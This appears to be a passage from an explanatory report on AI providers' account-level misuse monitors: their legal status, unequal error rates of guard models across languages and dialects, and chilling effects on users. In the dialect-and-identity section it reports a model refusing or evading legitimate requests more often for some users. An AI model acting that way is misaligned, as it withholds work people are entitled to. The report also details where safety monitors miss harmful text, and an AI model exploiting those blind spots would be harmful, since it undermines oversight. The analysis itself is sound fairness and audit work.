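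A misuse monitor would probably count as automated decision-making technology under Colorado's AI law. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* describes this category broadly as technology that uses computation on personal data to generate output. But the law applies only when the technology materially influences a "consequential decision" in certain areas of life. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* gives employment, housing and healthcare as examples, and access to a chatbot doesn't fit any of them.

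### Lawful practices and legal risks

American law lets AI providers do many things that courts wouldn't accept from police or prosecutors. The legal risk rises mainly when a provider acts for the government, shares its ratings, or harms people through errors it hasn't tried to measure. The table gives likely outcomes because courts have decided few cases about AI accounts.

| Practice | What it resembles | Likely legal position |
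|---|---|---|
| Refusing more requests because of old flags | Using a defendant's bad character as evidence | Generally lawful, but possibly unfair if serious errors go unmeasured |
| Restricting an account because of a shared network | Searching every customer in a tavern | Generally lawful for a private company |
| Reading a flagged chat and reporting a threat to life | A police search | Lawful if the company acts on its own initiative and in good faith |
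| Searching particular users' chats because the police asked | A police search | Probably needs a warrant |
| Pooling bans in a database that providers check before accepting customers | Credit reporting | Probably covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Giving users a worse score because of their race | Punishing people for their status | Illegal under a federal law on equal rights to make contracts |

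The tester's contract is unlikely to help, because providers' terms usually let them suspend anyone they believe has broken the rules. A Californian's best first step is probably to request the data. A tester in a state without a law entitling people to their data may have to rely on the provider's appeal form or a complaint to the FTC, which can investigate a company's practices but doesn't resolve individual disputes.

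## Who is wrongly flagged, and what users stop asking

A provider that lowered users' scores because of their race would break American law. But even a monitor that has no information about users' race, religion or nationality can make more mistakes about some groups than others.

Suppose a nurse in Cairo asks a chatbot in Arabic how much of a sedative would kill a patient. The monitor may have been trained on very few Arabic examples. The nurse shares a network address with many other customers of the same mobile company, some of whom may be criminals. The nurse also uses a VPN, as many criminals do, and has a job in which lethal doses are an everyday concern. If each of these four facts doubled the chance of a false flag, and the effects multiplied, a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise to 1.6%.

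### Errors across languages

Researchers found unequal errors in social media filters before chatbots became popular. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech data were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data, who were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

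Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review that early work and test five open systems in eleven languages. Three are *guard models*, language models trained to judge whether text is safe. The harmless test cases look like hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The harmful ones express hatred without slurs or swearing. The table shows results for two of the guard models.

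| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless cases flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful cases missed | PolyGuard: harmless cases flagged | PolyGuard: hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false flags, because most of it doesn't resemble hate speech. The comparison between languages is more useful. For both models, false flags varied between languages no more than chance would produce, but missed hate speech varied much more.

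Hindi shows why an audit needs both figures. The two models wrongly flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but only because they recognised so little of it. An audit that reported only false flags would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group.

The larger version of Qwen3Guard did better on average, but not in every language. Across nine languages, the smallest version ranked a hateful case above a harmless one 65% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the 8B version. In Arabic the rate rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%, barely better than guessing.

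All three researchers run or advise a company that sells a different approach to moderation, so they have an interest in these systems doing badly. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. But the gaps in how much hate speech the models miss are too large for either fact to explain.

If a monitor misses misuse in a language it handles poorly, making it more sensitive in that language can cause it to flag more harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that wrongly flagged more harmless text in Indian and Southeast Asian languages than in English, while missing little harmful text. The paper attributes this to limited training data. Only about 30% of the examples in those languages were harmful, compared with 45% in English, partly because the translation model had refused to translate many harmful ones.

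Two monitors can also agree barely more often than chance on text in the same language. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) measured how well two standard safety classifiers agreed with a calibrated judge on Bengali text, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 0.667 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.014. The paper attributes the disagreement to different thresholds, noting that Llama Guard flagged 15.4% of the texts and the judge put 15.8% in its strictest category. That explanation seems incomplete, since two monitors can flag the same number of texts without flagging the same ones.

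### Dialects and stated identities

Differences within English can matter as much as differences between languages. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators in five dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged only 8% in Jamaican English, so an unfamiliar dialect isn't always flagged more often. Adding typos to the standard prompts hardly changed the filter's false positive rate, so it was apparently reacting to features of particular dialects rather than to unusual spelling in general.

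OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter the company offers to developers, made the opposite mistake, missing most harmful prompts. It detected 30% of those in standard English and 25% of those in Jamaican English, and it flagged at most about 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any dialect. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, and the language model may have exaggerated the dialects, so real differences could be smaller.

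Stating your identity can affect how often a model refuses you differently from writing in a dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two models the same tasks from users who either stated their race or nationality or wrote in a dialect. Google's Gemma 3 refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Writing in African American English removed nearly all of that difference. The other model never refused.

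However, only 38 of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals were explicit policy blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that users received unequal service than that they were unequally suspected of misuse.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1's refusals varied by nationality, though the model may have refused prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions. The paper also notes that tests of a model's output can't detect whether a request was escalated to a reviewer or rerouted to another model. For the same reason, outsiders would have difficulty detecting a biased risk tier by sending test prompts to ChatGPT.

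None of these audits covers the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to score accounts. Unequal errors seem common in similar systems, but their size and direction vary so much that each provider would have to measure the errors in its own system.

### How an account score magnifies a small difference

A monitor that is slightly unfair to a group can become very unfair once a provider adds up each user's flags. Suppose everyone in two groups of innocent users sends 200 requests. The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of one group's requests and 0.2% of the other's, and its errors are otherwise random. The table shows how many people the provider would review, depending on how many flags it requires.

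| Flags that trigger a review | People reviewed per million, at 0.1% | People reviewed per million, at 0.2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181,000 | 330,000 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,130 | 7,840 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 59 | 27 |

When flags are rare, doubling a group's error rate roughly doubles its innocent users' chance of reaching the limit for each flag required. They become about 8 times as likely to reach a limit of three flags and 32 times as likely to reach a limit of five. A higher limit protects nearly all innocent users, but the few it still catches come overwhelmingly from the group with the higher error rate.

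A past flag can increase the difference further if it leads to closer monitoring. Suppose that any flag in one month makes the monitor four times as likely to flag the user's harmless requests in the next. Someone in the first group who sends 200 requests a month has an 18% chance of a false flag in a normal month and a 55% chance in a month of closer monitoring. Over several years, this person would spend about 29% of the time under closer monitoring, and someone in the other group would spend about 62%. If flags didn't affect later monitoring, the two would get a false flag in only 18% and 33% of months.

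To keep these extra flags from inflating the score, a provider can record which flags the monitor would have raised at its normal sensitivity, and count only those. It could still use the extra flags to block dangerous answers.

### When a record clears an innocent user

History can also help people like the nurse, whose questions about sedatives a monitor without memory would keep blocking.

Suppose reviewers check ten of the nurse's flagged questions and find them all harmless. If reviewers would find half of a typical misuser's flagged requests harmful, a misuser would have one chance in 1,024 of passing ten independent checks. The ten reviews would reduce the odds that the nurse is a misuser about a thousandfold. The provider could then answer the nurse's questions about doses while still blocking a request for malware.

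This only works if the provider records that a flag was wrong. An unreviewed flag will normally count against the nurse, even if it was wrong. The reviewer also has to understand the conversation, so Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them.

A user's good record should probably lower the provider's suspicion of familiar kinds of requests much more than of new kinds, because a thief could take over the nurse's account, or a criminal could build up a good record by asking innocent medical questions.

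Account scoring can correct unequal errors or magnify them. It is likely to magnify them if software counts the flags and people review only the accounts with the highest totals, because most mistaken flags then go unnoticed and stay on the record.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

A nurse can avoid being wrongly flagged by not asking about sedatives. The best-known studies of such self-censorship are about the revelations of June 2013, when documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the US government's online surveillance programme.

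Penney (2016) examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports that 415 people rated how sensitive the subjects were, for example by saying whether they would delete their browser history after reading about them. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, average monthly views fell by about 527,000, or 19.5%, after the surveillance disclosures.

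Penney also fitted trend lines to the months before and after June 2013 and found an immediate drop of over 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which had unusual traffic, the drop was about 20%.

The change in the averages is the weaker evidence. The study counted only views from desktop computers, as The Signpost points out, and readers were gradually switching to phones. The switch would lower the average even if nobody was afraid, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden drop in one month. The trend analysis relies on only 32 monthly totals, though, and one article accounted for about a third of the drop.

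Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries. The Signpost reports a 5% fall in sensitive searches. One version of the paper reports a fall of roughly 10% in searches for terms that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the government. Google Trends gives an index of popularity, not a count, so it is hard to tell how many searches people gave up.

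Surveys suggest a smaller effect. In one survey of Muslim Americans, 77.2% said they didn't know any other Muslims who had changed their online behaviour to avoid surveillance, according to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. But people might not admit such a change to a telephone interviewer, and their friends might not know about it.

Surveillance is meant to discourage people who are planning attacks, and some of the missing Wikipedia readers may have been among them, but they can't have accounted for more than a tiny share of half a million monthly views. Monitoring a chatbot involves the same trade-off. A warning might deter 50 of 100 misusers and 10,000 of a million innocent users. That could be worthwhile if the misusers wanted help with a biological weapon and the innocent users gave up an idle question, but it would be much harder to defend if the misusers wanted to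 send spam and the innocent users needed to know about a dangerous drug interaction.

### What people tell chatbots and what they withhold

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, they didn't believe their chats would stay private, but nearly half had still discussed their health with chatbots, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

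In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a colleague, a doctor, a therapist or someone close to them. The figure was 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it benefits if people worry about how much they share, but the result fits the other evidence.

Chatbots appeal to some people because no human is listening. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. A third said they feared judgement from the people they considered turning to, and 26% hadn't wanted to burden anyone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and reached a similar conclusion. They most often turned to AI because they saw drawbacks to telling another person, not because they couldn't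 get care.

These people may have the most to lose from visible monitoring. If they believe a reviewer might read the conversation or call the police, the chatbot loses much of its advantage over a human listener. Some might talk to a person instead, which could be better for them, but others might not talk to anyone.

Users seem to avoid a few subjects. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which chatbot users said they rarely shared criminal records, religious beliefs or political views. Most people, though, have no reason to mention a criminal record to a chatbot. People who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing more in most categories. They may have felt safer because no company could read their conversations, but they also differ from other users in many ways.

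Expectations may also have changed since some of these surveys. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after Anthropic detected messages to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office with a gun and contacted the authorities (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*).

Cheon and colleagues also had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed exactly which facts lead it to report a user to the police, or whether it tells the user afterwards. A novelist who wants help with a shooting scene therefore can't tell from the published rules how risky the question is, and may decide not to ask.

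### Whether a lasting record deters more than a refusal

In theory, a record should deter people more than a refusal because it raises the cost of a false flag. Suppose a borderline question is worth $5 to the security tester and has a 10% chance of triggering a false flag. If a flag leads only to a refusal that wastes $1 of the tester's time, the expected cost is 10 cents and the tester should ask. If each flag also adds a 5% chance of losing an account worth $2,000, the expected cost rises by $10 and the tester is better off not asking.

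People with the most valuable accounts are therefore the most likely to hold back questions. A criminal who can buy another account for a few dollars has much less reason to worry, so a record could deter honest professionals more than the people the provider wants to stop.

What users stop asking depends on what they know about the scoring. A secret score can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it, but a rumour of one might deter people whose questions would never count against them. Publishing the rules could therefore frighten some users and reassure others. Expiry dates should make a record less frightening, because an old mistake eventually stops counting against the user.

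*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a formal model in which people censor themselves more as surveillance improves. It mentions that Twitter users in Hong Kong removed old posts and restricted their accounts after a new national security law. That fits the idea that people worry about records of what they have already said. But the law also made punishments harsher, and a government that punishes dissent is much more frightening than a company that closes chatbot accounts.

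No published study seems to have separated the effect of a lasting record from that of a refusal. A provider could do so by recruiting volunteers and telling them all that it will refuse harmful requests. It would tell half of them that it will keep no record, and the other half that it will keep any flags for a year. Both groups would use the same model, and researchers would count how many people in each asked harmless questions on sensitive subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 20% to 16%, the trial would need about 1,450 people in each group. Researchers should also ask participants whether they took their questions elsewhere, because switching to another chatbot is less harmful than going without an answer.

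Without such a trial, self-censorship can make a monitor look better than it is. In the first example of precision, the monitor screened 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, and about 15% of its flags were correct. If fear kept users from sending half of the harmless requests, precision would rise to 27%, even though the monitor hadn't improved and users had gone without thousands of answers.

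### Separate scores and fewer inputs

A provider can reduce both unequal errors and self-censorship by keeping a separate score for each kind of risk. A security tester's flags for scanning servers would then not affect how their medical questions are scored, and someone could discuss suicidal thoughts without worrying about losing access to a coding tool.

Separate scores also reduce random errors. The busy innocent user in the earlier example had a 32% chance of getting at least three false flags. If those flags were equally likely to fall into four categories, the chance of getting three in any one category would be only about 6%. Separate scores do little for the tester, whose flags all fall into the same category. They could also hide a plan that combines several kinds of misuse, such as hacking a laboratory to steal a pathogen's genetic sequence. To catch such plans, the provider could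 count flags across categories only when the requests are clearly connected.

Limiting the score to evidence of misuse would help too. A request for working ransomware is evidence, but a user's country, religion or general mood isn't. A VPN login may help detect a stolen account, but it shouldn't raise the misuse score. Occupation is harder to judge, since it can explain innocent requests as well as attract suspicion. The provider could use it only when the user volunteers it, and only to lower the score.

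Users would also need to trust that the provider won't later use their conversations for another purpose. Cheon and colleagues argue that even when a company has good reason to warn the police about a danger, using the same conversation to punish the user needs a separate justification. A company can't control what prosecutors do, but it can send only the messages the police need to prevent harm.

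Removing sensitive inputs doesn't by itself make a score fair, because the text still contains the user's language and dialect. The filter that flagged so many harmless prompts in Chicano English had no information about ethnicity.

### Studying use in aggregate

For many purposes, a provider doesn't need to know who sent a request. To find out whether phishing requests are becoming more common or a new jailbreak is spreading, it can group similar conversations, remove account details, and report only groups with, say, at least 1,000 users. Staff could use the results to improve the monitor without building a record on anyone.

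The same method could reveal self-censorship. If a provider announced a stricter reporting policy in some countries before others, it could check whether users asked fewer harmless questions about medicines or extremism only where it had announced the policy. This would resemble Penney's study but have a better comparison group.

Aggregate analysis can't replace all account-level scoring, because it doesn't stop a particular attacker. Its minimum group size also hides rare but very dangerous misuse, such as three people asking how to spread the same pathogen. A provider would still need request-level blocks for those cases, and perhaps a limited account record of repeated attempts.

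### Testing error rates by group

To find unequal errors, a provider has to test enough cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a monitor's normal error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language are usually enough to detect a language with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per language. Comparing the best and worst languages is misleading because, with ten languages and 100 cases in each, chance alone produces a gap of about nine points, even if the monitor's true error rate is the same in every language.

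A good misuse monitor should have a much lower false positive rate than that, so testing it takes larger samples. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless requests per group. Nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, so reviewers could run the monitor on that many and read only the 24 to 47 it is likely to flag. If the provider uses a language model to judge those flags, people should check its verdicts too, as researchers did for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a test of two models in ten languages.

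Language is easy to identify from the text, but dialect and ethnicity aren't, and guessing them for every account would create the kind of profile a provider should avoid. The provider could instead pay native speakers to write test conversations or ask volunteers to share their own. Each test set must also include harmful cases, because otherwise a monitor that flags nothing would look perfectly fair.

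The provider should also test what happens to whole accounts. In the example with two groups, an audit of single requests would show that one group's error rate was twice the other's. An audit of 2,000 innocent accounts from each group would show about two people facing a review in one group and 16 in the other.

If the monitor does treat a group worse, better training data may be a safer fix than a higher threshold, which would let more real misuse through. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard American English, its false positive rates for other dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Replacing 1% of the training data with dialect examples cut the difference to about 0.1 points. The retrained filter classified almost every test prompt correctly, which suggests the test was fairly easy, so real monitors will probably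 be harder to fix.
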